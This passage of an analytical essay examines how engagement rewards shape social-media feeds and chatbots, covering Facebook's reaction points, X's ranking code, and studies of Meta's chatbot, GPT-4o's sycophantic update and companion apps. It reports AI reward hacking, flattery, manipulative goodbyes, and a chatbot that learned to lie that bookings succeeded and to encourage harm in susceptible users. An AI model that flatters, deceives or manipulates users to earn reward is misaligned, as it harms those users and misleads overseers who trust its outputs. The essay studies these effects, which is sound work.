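Comparing posts by the same agent avoids this problem and gives a different result. Among the agents that had posted toxic content, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. Strong training pressure could favour toxic posts even if weak pressure discouraged them, as in the earlier example of angry drafts that usually fail but occasionally do extremely well.

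Chirper doesn't test the effects of engagement-based training, since nobody used the likes to train the agents. The agents could still influence one another, because they could search for trending posts and, over time, became more similar to the accounts they followed. The readers were also language models, and their tastes may not match those of people. One of the main themes of the toxic posts was hostility toward humans, including the hashtag #KillAllHumans, which would not unite a human audience in the same way.

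### How the predictions fared

The table compares these results with the earlier predictions, whose ratings reflect the strength of the evidence behind them.

| Feature and reward | Prediction | Closest result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, shares or comments | Strong | No experiment measured it | Untested |
| Outrage, reactions | Weak | Reddit votes made most models less toxic on chat prompts, with mixed results on Reddit conversations | Not supported, but toxicity is a poor substitute for outrage |
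| Out-group hostility, reactions | Weak | Populist language rose in all eight election comparisons | Some support, though the reward was votes |
| Negativity, clicks | Strong | Meta didn't analyse AdLlama's wording | Untested |
| Curiosity gap, clicks | Weak | Meta didn't analyse AdLlama's wording | Untested |
| Length, clicks | Weak | AdLlama needed a length penalty | Supported |
| Length, comments or reactions | Absent | Longer LinkedIn posts got more of both | Probably wrong |
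| Engagement bait, comments | Weak | Requests went with many more comments on LinkedIn | Better evidence, but no training test |
| Dares, reactions | Absent | Unsafe encouragement showed no reliable change | Consistent |
| Flattery, reactions | Strong | Reddit votes mostly reduced sycophancy or left it near zero | Contradicted for public votes |

The two strong predictions that most need testing, on outrage and on negative words, therefore remain unresolved. The prediction about length needs revising because it was based on headlines and tweets, which leave little room for extra words, whereas a LinkedIn post can run to hundreds of words.

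The table has no row for invented facts, although Qwen added more numbers to news posts with both of El and Zou's audiences when it learned from text feedback. Research on viral wording could easily miss this change. A post that reports 80 deaths instead of 78 has the same length, tone and number of angry words, so only someone who checks the article will notice the difference.

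## Chatbots rewarded on reactions and return visits

A public post can get engagement from people who dislike it, but a chatbot's reply has only one reader. All of the chatbot's reward comes from that user tapping a heart, writing again or coming back the next day, so an attack on a political party goes unrewarded unless that user responds to it.

A chatbot also has more information about its reader than the writer of a post does. In the earlier notation, the prompt x in the reward r(x, y) includes everything the user has said so far. A post has to suit a mixed audience, but a chatbot can learn to reply differently to a user who is furious with a landlord and one who is calm. Rewards from private conversations should therefore mostly teach a chatbot to please each user or keep that user from leaving, and outrage should appear only where it does one of these.

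### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained their heart-predicting reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot. Because hearts were rare, they raised the share of hearted replies in the training data to 10%. They then used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests.

Next they used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training favoured the highest-scoring of four drafts and included a KL penalty. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

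| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is clear, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and that calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many.

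Han and colleagues describe the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage means little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under the formula for paired comparisons, which gives a better idea of the size, a gap of 0.25 points corresponds to annotators preferring the original version's reply about 56% of the time.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also showed reward hacking, raising the measured score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. It overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and, when one user typed gibberish, said goodbye turn after turn. The researchers reported no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, but "bye" had already become almost three times as common. In one of their samples,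 the lower-weight version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

The goodbyes probably contributed little to the extra hearts. Even if needless goodbyes were twice as likely as other replies to get a heart, as those in the training data were, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone.

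This confirms the prediction that rewarding a chatbot for heart reactions makes it warmer and more likely to say goodbye. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot agreed with users who were wrong.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was trained partly on user ratings, and OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about a day.

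ChatGPT is trained with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI reports no comparison of the update with and without the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company investigated and concluded that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

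User approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the released version, known internally as HH, had won the A/B test on user preference and return visits. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to continue the conversation and praise the user. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts. An A/B test based on approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval, because flattery can raise the score in both training and the test.

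Complaints began almost immediately after the full release. The people who complained may not have been typical users. Repeated exposure may also matter, since someone can enjoy one flattering answer and be tired of the flattery by the tenth.

OpenAI changed its release process in response. It said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
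- add sycophancy tests to the release checks
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users volunteer to try certain models early.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The release checks can stop a flattering model from reaching users, but they don't remove the incentive to flatter during training. OpenAI still described user ratings as often useful.

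Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. Those cases don't show how much the rating reward contributed, because HH was available for only a few days and the reporters had no comparison group using a less agreeable chatbot.

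In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, and some protested. These users had chosen to stay with the old model, so their attachment is weak evidence of what most users wanted.

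### Rewards for continuing and returning

Some companion apps had rewarded their chatbots for longer conversations well before this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a reward model chose the one to send. The researchers compared reward models that predicted whether the user would keep writing, whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another version, or both. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

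| Predicted behaviour | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that predicted whether a conversation would continue lengthened conversations the most, but the one that predicted whether users would accept a reply increased long-term use about twice as much. The margins of error on the last column are about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, replies that prolong a conversation don't necessarily bring users back later. Irvine and colleagues measured users' behaviour but not the tone of the chosen replies, so the experiment can't show whether either reward favoured flattery.

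*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a more recent three-week experiment with about 6,700 users in each group. The trained chatbot raised next-day return by 2.15 percentage points but left total active minutes unchanged. Its users also expressed more appreciation, agreement and positive emotion, and less disagreement. Users may agree more because a chatbot explains things better or because it tells them what they already think, and only the second would suggest sycophancy.

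Nie and colleagues, who developed chat characters at Meta, became wary of using reactions directly as a reward. They found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and that models trained to predict such signals could rely on the type of conversation instead of the reply itself. The team used predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversation only to help select training examples. For reward training, they relied mainly on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging.

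Seven of the eight versions the team released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The exception was V12, which reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%. The reward model scored V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, an unusually high win rate, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

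Nie and colleagues also found that hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. They removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the model imitating earlier messages in the conversation. Emojis may also have spread because they accompanied warm wording that earned reward, as in the earlier example of the tame foxes.

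Developers who reward return visits don't necessarily regard them as a measure of benefit. Zhu and colleagues defend rewarding them in their mental-health chatbot partly because people must come back before anyone can measure longer-term clinical effects. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which uses a return within six hours as one of its signals, states that its target is not user welfare. Someone may return because the first answer was useful, or because it wasn't and they have to ask again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That is a correlation, and people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more.

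### Replies to a goodbye

Rewarding heart reactions led Meta's chatbot to say goodbye too readily, but some companion apps try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps, and classified the replies. Manipulative replies tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding them back.

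The rate of manipulative replies was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none.

These apps earn more when people stay longer, but the audit doesn't show that a reward for engagement taught them these replies. A model could also have learned them from clingy characters in fiction, or be following the description of the character it plays. Chai had published a method that rewarded continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps. Its system may have changed by the time of the audit.

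De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received one of six replies and could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar goodbye and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
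|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of manipulation, because the neutral reply closed the conversation while the others invited a response. An ordinary question, such as "Any plans for tonight?", would also have been a useful control.

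Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, which works like a curiosity-gap headline. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Across the manipulative replies, anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, which suggests short, irritated answers. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of users had repeated that they were leaving, and a reward based on the number of messages would count those repeated goodbyes.

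The "one more thing" reply was the most effective at keeping people talking and didn't measurably increase their intention to quit. Rewarding either continued conversation or return visits could therefore favour it. Rewarding continued conversation might also favour the needy and coercive replies, but rewarding return visits might discourage them if people act on their stated intention to quit.

### Training on susceptible users

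Average results can hide how a reward changes a chatbot's treatment of a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users rated the chatbot highly when it supported their harmful wishes. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence when talking to such users. In another task, simulated users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

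The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy task susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. The formula for the ideal trained model helps explain why, because the probability of a reply to prompt x depends on the rewards for replies to x. High ratings from 98% of users for good advice therefore don't cancel the reward for giving the rest bad advice. The chatbot only needs some clue in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. In most of these experiments the clue was a description of the user as gullible or dependent, but the result also held without such a description.

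Ordinary checks could easily miss this. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In an A/B test, its effect on those users would appear as a slight rise in average ratings.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking.

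Because the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, the experiments show what a model can learn if such users exist. They don't measure how common such users are or how strongly real people would reward the same replies.

### Outrage and agreement with an angry user

None of these studies compared moral outrage in a chatbot's replies before and after the reward, but most of the changes they did measure suggest a move away from outrage. Rewarding Meta's chatbot for heart reactions made it more cheerful. Across the 15 versions of Meta's chat characters, positive replies rose from about 45% to 60%, while preachy ones fell from about 25% to under 18%. However, preachiness here means lecturing the user, and a chatbot can stop doing that while still condemning other people.

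Two results suggest the opposite. OpenAI listed "fueling anger" as a fault of its April update, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. Both could involve outrage that starts with the user.

Suppose a user writes angrily that a colleague stole credit for their work, and the chatbot replies that the colleague is a disgrace and deserves to be exposed. The reply expresses moral outrage, but the chatbot may have learned only to agree with users. If so, it would respond calmly to a user who described the same event calmly, whereas a chatbot that had learned to express outrage in general would condemn the colleague in both cases.

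A reply that agrees with an angry user should therefore count as outraged text, but not as evidence that the reward favours outrage regardless of who is reading. An increase in such replies is also easy to overlook. If 5% of prompts are angry and training raises the share of outraged replies to them from 20% to 50%, those replies rise only from 1% to 2.5% of all replies. A test that used only calm prompts would miss the increase.

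The anger in the companion-app experiments is different because it is directed at the chatbot itself. A reply in which the chatbot describes grabbing a departing user by the arm expresses no moral outrage, but it can work as private rage bait, since people who are angry at it write back. Rewarding further messages would encourage such replies, but rewarding return visits probably wouldn't, because people who read that reply were much more inclined to quit the app.

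## Changing what the ranking formula rewards

If rewarding engagement teaches people and text generators to write angrily, an obvious remedy is to reward something else. Social media companies have changed the weights in their ranking formulas, lowered the scores of posts with unwanted features, and added terms for what users say they want. A developer can change a text generator's reward in the same ways.

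When a company changes its ranking formula for everyone, writers can notice and adapt, so the outcome is evidence of how the new reward affects what they write. Researchers who reorder feeds for a few thousand volunteers can measure the effect on readers more reliably, but the people whose posts they move never find out and so have no reason to write differently.

### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

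In 2017, Facebook began to weight emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", five times as heavily as likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Users choose these reactions less often than likes, so each one may mean more. But a staff member warned that the change could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

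A bigger change followed in January 2018, when Facebook reorganised its News Feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the internal point system:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

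Facebook multiplied these points by a further factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected some measures of engagement to fall. Internal documents show that Facebook was also worried because likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017. In tests in August 2018, the new formula had mixed effects on engagement. It reduced the time people spent on Facebook, but it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

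In Facebook's surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Its data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*. By October 2021, Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the earlier formula by arguing that the extra weight mostly promoted posts that people loved, since users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". That is true of the total, but a feed ranks posts one at a time, and angry reactions can decide the position of a post that attracts mostly anger.

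Suppose one post shows a friend's holiday photos and another attacks a politician. A real feed would use predicted responses, but the arithmetic is the same with actual counts.

| | Holiday photos | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 400 | 100 |
| "Love" reactions | 20 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 60 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 10 |
| Score if every response earns 1 point | 424 | 170 |
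| Score with the 2018 points | 620 | 700 |
| Score with "angry" cut to zero | 620 | 400 |

The attack ranks first under the 2018 points, and cutting the value of the angry reaction to zero puts the photos back on top. But if the attack had drawn 20 comments instead of 10, it would still score 700 after the cut and stay ahead. People who are angry enough to tap the emoji are often angry enough to comment, and a comment earned six times as many points as the emoji did before the cut.

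Facebook was slower to change how it rewarded comments and reshares. Part of the formula promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that giving this part less weight for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Its integrity team wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a meeting memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure the formula was built to raise. In 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

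### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed post about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Its posts about self-care and animals were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

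Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These accounts are some of the most direct evidence that writers adapt to a ranking formula, but they come from people with reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to say that an algorithm made it negative. Politics was also changing. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, and those clashes would have angered people under any formula. Not every provocative publisher benefited, either, since traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart fell by 46%.

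Even so, the Polish party's shift is far larger than the 2% to 3% that Brady and colleagues found among ordinary Twitter users when feedback doubled. A party's media team resembles a text generator rewarded on engagement more closely than an ordinary user does, because it tracks the results of many posts and can drop a style that isn't working without much concern for what friends will think.

Developers can make a similar change to a text generator by reweighting its reward. Let w be the weight they give to angry reactions, and let a be the number of extra angry reactions that an angry post gets compared with a calm one. If the posts don't differ in any other way, training multiplies the ideal model's odds of writing an angry post by exp(w·a/β). If a weight of 5 multiplies the odds by 32, a weight of 1 multiplies them by 2. A weight of zero leaves the odds unchanged, so it doesn't make the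 model calmer than it was before training. Angry posts can also still earn reward through comments.

Meta's experiment with hearts offers some evidence that reweighting works in practice, since a smaller weight on predicted hearts led to less reward hacking.

### X's boost for friends' posts

X has tried changing whose replies count. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced a "small tweak" that would make users' posts more visible to their mutuals (people who follow each other). In the announcement, which thezvi (2026) reproduces in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, Bier said that the algorithm had lacked data on mutuals and that replies had come to feel like a battleground with strangers. Moon (2026) reported the same change in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

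Bier made a much stronger claim on 18 August, in response to the study by Epstein and colleagues. According to 404 Media, Bier said that X had multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for friends' posts and that this had reduced rage bait by an order of magnitude. Bier had left the job by then, and X did not respond to the study. The claim doesn't contradict the study, whose data are from 2024.

Suppose a user has a 3% chance of replying to a stranger's provocative post and a 0.5% chance of replying to a friend's ordinary one. Before the change, the stranger's post earns six times as many points for replies. Afterwards, the friend's post counts as if it had a 7.5% chance, so it earns two and a half times as many as the stranger's. But the boost applies to angry replies as well as friendly ones, so it also helps friends who post rage bait.

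The size of the effect is much less certain, because Bier didn't define rage bait or publish any counts. *Twitter Thoughts For You* found that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 posts in the feed after the July change, up from 27% in April. Posts from strangers therefore fell from 73% to 63%, or by about a seventh. For rage bait from strangers to fall tenfold in that feed, the remaining strangers' posts would also have to contain much less of it. Other users said that nearly everything they saw now came from people they followed, and for them a reduction close to tenfold is plausible. Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement (*Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). X evidently made a relevant change, but there is no good evidence that rage bait fell by 90% across the platform.

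The boost seems to have lasted. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of X's public code from December 2026, Mick puts a predicted reply between accounts that follow each other at 20 points and a like at 0.708, so one such reply is worth about 28 likes.

A developer could give more weight to responses from people who already have a relationship with the generator's account. This would reduce the reward for provoking strangers, but it might also teach the generator to collect mutual followers. El and Zou, Scott and Roberts, and Meta's advertising team all rewarded responses regardless of who knew whom, so their experiments don't show whether this would work.

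### Taking credit away from bait

Facebook started demoting engagement bait in 2017, the year after it announced measures against clickbait headlines. To demote bait, a platform needs software that recognises it, and can then lower the score of any post the software flags. Writers can respond by dropping the bait or rewording it so that the software misses it.

X has built a narrower version. According to Mick, X uses its Grok model to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. X's description of the label for replies states that "Predicted replies are not counted" when it ranks the post. Suppose a mutual has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two terms, the post scores

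0.05 × 0.708 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.435.

With the label, only the 0.035 from likes remains, so the post loses 92% of its score. Mick believes that X has turned this on, but the final switch is not in the public code.

The label targets posts that push for replies, but a writer can get replies without asking for them. *Twitter Thoughts For You* describes how its author went viral on X a few times, always with posts that were at least slightly toxic and left readers room to object. A label designed to catch "Comment YES below" might miss a statement that thousands of people want to correct. Penalising explicit requests could then give rage bait a relative advantage.

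Writers also adapt in ways that make posts less useful. Many users believe that X shows posts with links to fewer people, although X denies penalising them. A critic quoted in *Twitter Thoughts For You* argues that popular accounts have responded by citing newspapers without linking to the articles. This lets them keep the source's credibility and avoid the supposed penalty, but makes the claim harder for readers to check.

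X's code also contains a rule called "negativity", which Mick says is switched off. If switched on, the rule would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% when the post got more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. This looks like a poor test for anger, since rage bait on Japanese X drew only slightly more reposts than other posts. An appeal to find a missing person might also get a high ratio of reposts to likes.

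A generator can learn to use an unrewarded feature more often if that feature tends to appear with a rewarded one, as may have happened with emojis in Meta's chat characters. A penalty can cancel this indirect advantage, provided the software recognises the feature. Developers can also remove the correlation before training, as Han and colleagues did with length.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

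A platform can also lower the rank of hostile posts directly, whatever responses they get. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on X, run without the company's help. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. The researchers recruited 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had at least some politics in their feeds. Each participant installed a browser extension that could reorder the "For You" feed before it appeared.

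A language model checked every political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. By that definition, about a tenth of the posts people normally saw were hostile.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers changed no one's feed for the first three. They then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. In the table, an asterisk marks a difference that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

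| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Posts liked | 4.15% instead of 4.96%* | 5.46% instead of 4.48%* |
| Posts reposted | 0.46% instead of 0.74%* | 1.07% instead of 0.52%* |

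The effects on warmth are small and imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group. But the two changes had opposite effects of similar size, which would be unlikely if ranking made no difference. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each effect with about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. They don't show that either effect would last even three weeks, and the effects on anger and sadness had already faded by the final survey.

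Gauthier and colleagues switched users of X between the chronological and algorithmic feeds and found no effect on affective polarisation, but the switch changed everything about a feed at once. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts, so they had a better chance of detecting an effect of hostility.

Feeds with fewer hostile posts probably reduce engagement on X somewhat. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, although people with these feeds liked 16% fewer of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which describes the published version, reports that they spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Both versions show a difference in the same direction, but they disagree on whether such a small study can distinguish it from chance.

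In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement. It would lose engagement mainly by showing people less politics. The finding also counts against the prediction that a generator already assigned to write about politics will gain engagement by attacking the other side, though the comparison doesn't control for subject or author.

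The equivalent for a generator is a penalty on text that a language model classifies as hostile. Training on this penalty is harder than reordering a feed, because the people who wrote the posts in Piccardi's experiment knew nothing about the classifier, while a generator would learn from the classifier's score on every draft. If the penalty began at four of the eight features, the generator could learn to write posts with three, just as Williams and colleagues' chatbot replaced its lies about bookings with a tactic that their filter missed.

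### Ranking by what users say they want

Platforms can also ask users whether a post was worth seeing. Few people answer surveys, so a platform has to train a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's, then add those predictions to the ranking formula. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) reports that YouTube has long used survey answers to measure viewers' satisfaction. It also found that ordering comments by qualities such as constructiveness, instead of popularity or date, can improve how people rate the comments.

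Surveys can reveal problems that engagement data don't show, as Facebook's did in 2018, but a button can collect stated preferences more easily. X predicts the chance that a user will mark a post "not interested" and lowers the post's score accordingly. In Mick's reading of the code, the weight on this prediction went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, so a predicted "not interested" cancels about 79 predicted likes. But people also use the button for subjects that bore them, so the formula penalizes calm posts about cricket as well as rage bait.

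Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked people about their values instead of about particular posts. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues. Each user sets a weight for each value, a language model judges which values a post expresses, and software combines the two into a score:

score = w₁ · (caring) + w₂ · (tradition) + w₃ · (achievement) + …

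This has the same form as an engagement formula, but the user chooses the weights, and a weight can be negative. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.06. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings put every pair of posts in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. A value of 0.06 means that they agreed on 53% of pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on 50%.

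In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell which of two versions of their own feed followed their values, though they found it harder when they had adjusted several values at once. This shows that users' settings have a recognisable effect, which is necessary for such a system to be useful. The experiments don't show whether users would prefer the feed after a month, how much less they would use X, or whether they would feel differently about the other party.

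A feed built on a user's values could also exclude other people's values. Epstein, who worked on both studies, called the possibility of value echo chambers "a very scary and dark reality" in an interview with 404 Media. Milli and colleagues had a similar concern about ranking by stated preferences.

A developer can reward a generator on stated preferences by asking people to rate its drafts, which is already the standard way to train chatbots. Raters are unlikely to reward a reply for making them furious, but they may reward flattery. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often scored agreement higher than correction. Asking whether the text served its purpose, such as whether the reader learned something true, might work better than asking which reply someone likes, but readers often can't tell what is true.

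### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's approve of one post, while 55% and 50% approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, at 55% against 52.5%. One simple bridging score multiplies the two sides' approval rates. The first post scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, so the second ranks higher. An attack on one party can't easily get a high score, however much the other party enjoys it.

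Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test of this idea, which also included other approaches, in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to a normal feed or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. The right-hand column gives the closest equivalent change to a generator's training.

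| Alternative | What it did to the feed | Counterpart for a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | A bonus for those qualities |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | A bonus and a penalty |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | A bonus for surprising positions |
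| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | A reward from simulated readers on both sides |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets | Better source material, with no change in reward |

On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. The effect was very small, but the changes ran for months during an election and applied only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the usual feeds on their phones.

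Under the alternative rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences, and the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. Platforms could apparently adopt similar rankings without losing much use, but their users might not be happier.

Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging content can improve some outcomes, but their evidence for bridging in particular is weaker than their evidence for the five alternative rankings together. Only two of the five significantly reduced polarisation on their own. One combined bridging with a penalty for toxicity and outrage, and the other just added news. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the definition of bridging, did not significantly reduce polarisation, but with about 1,400 people in each group,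 the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

They also expect the effect to be larger if a whole platform adopted such a system, partly because writers would have an incentive to produce bridging content. That is possible, but writers might instead learn to produce whatever the software scores highly. For example, "I'm genuinely curious how any decent person could vote for them" is an insult phrased as curiosity. Real approval from both sides would be harder to fake than the qualities the software looks for.

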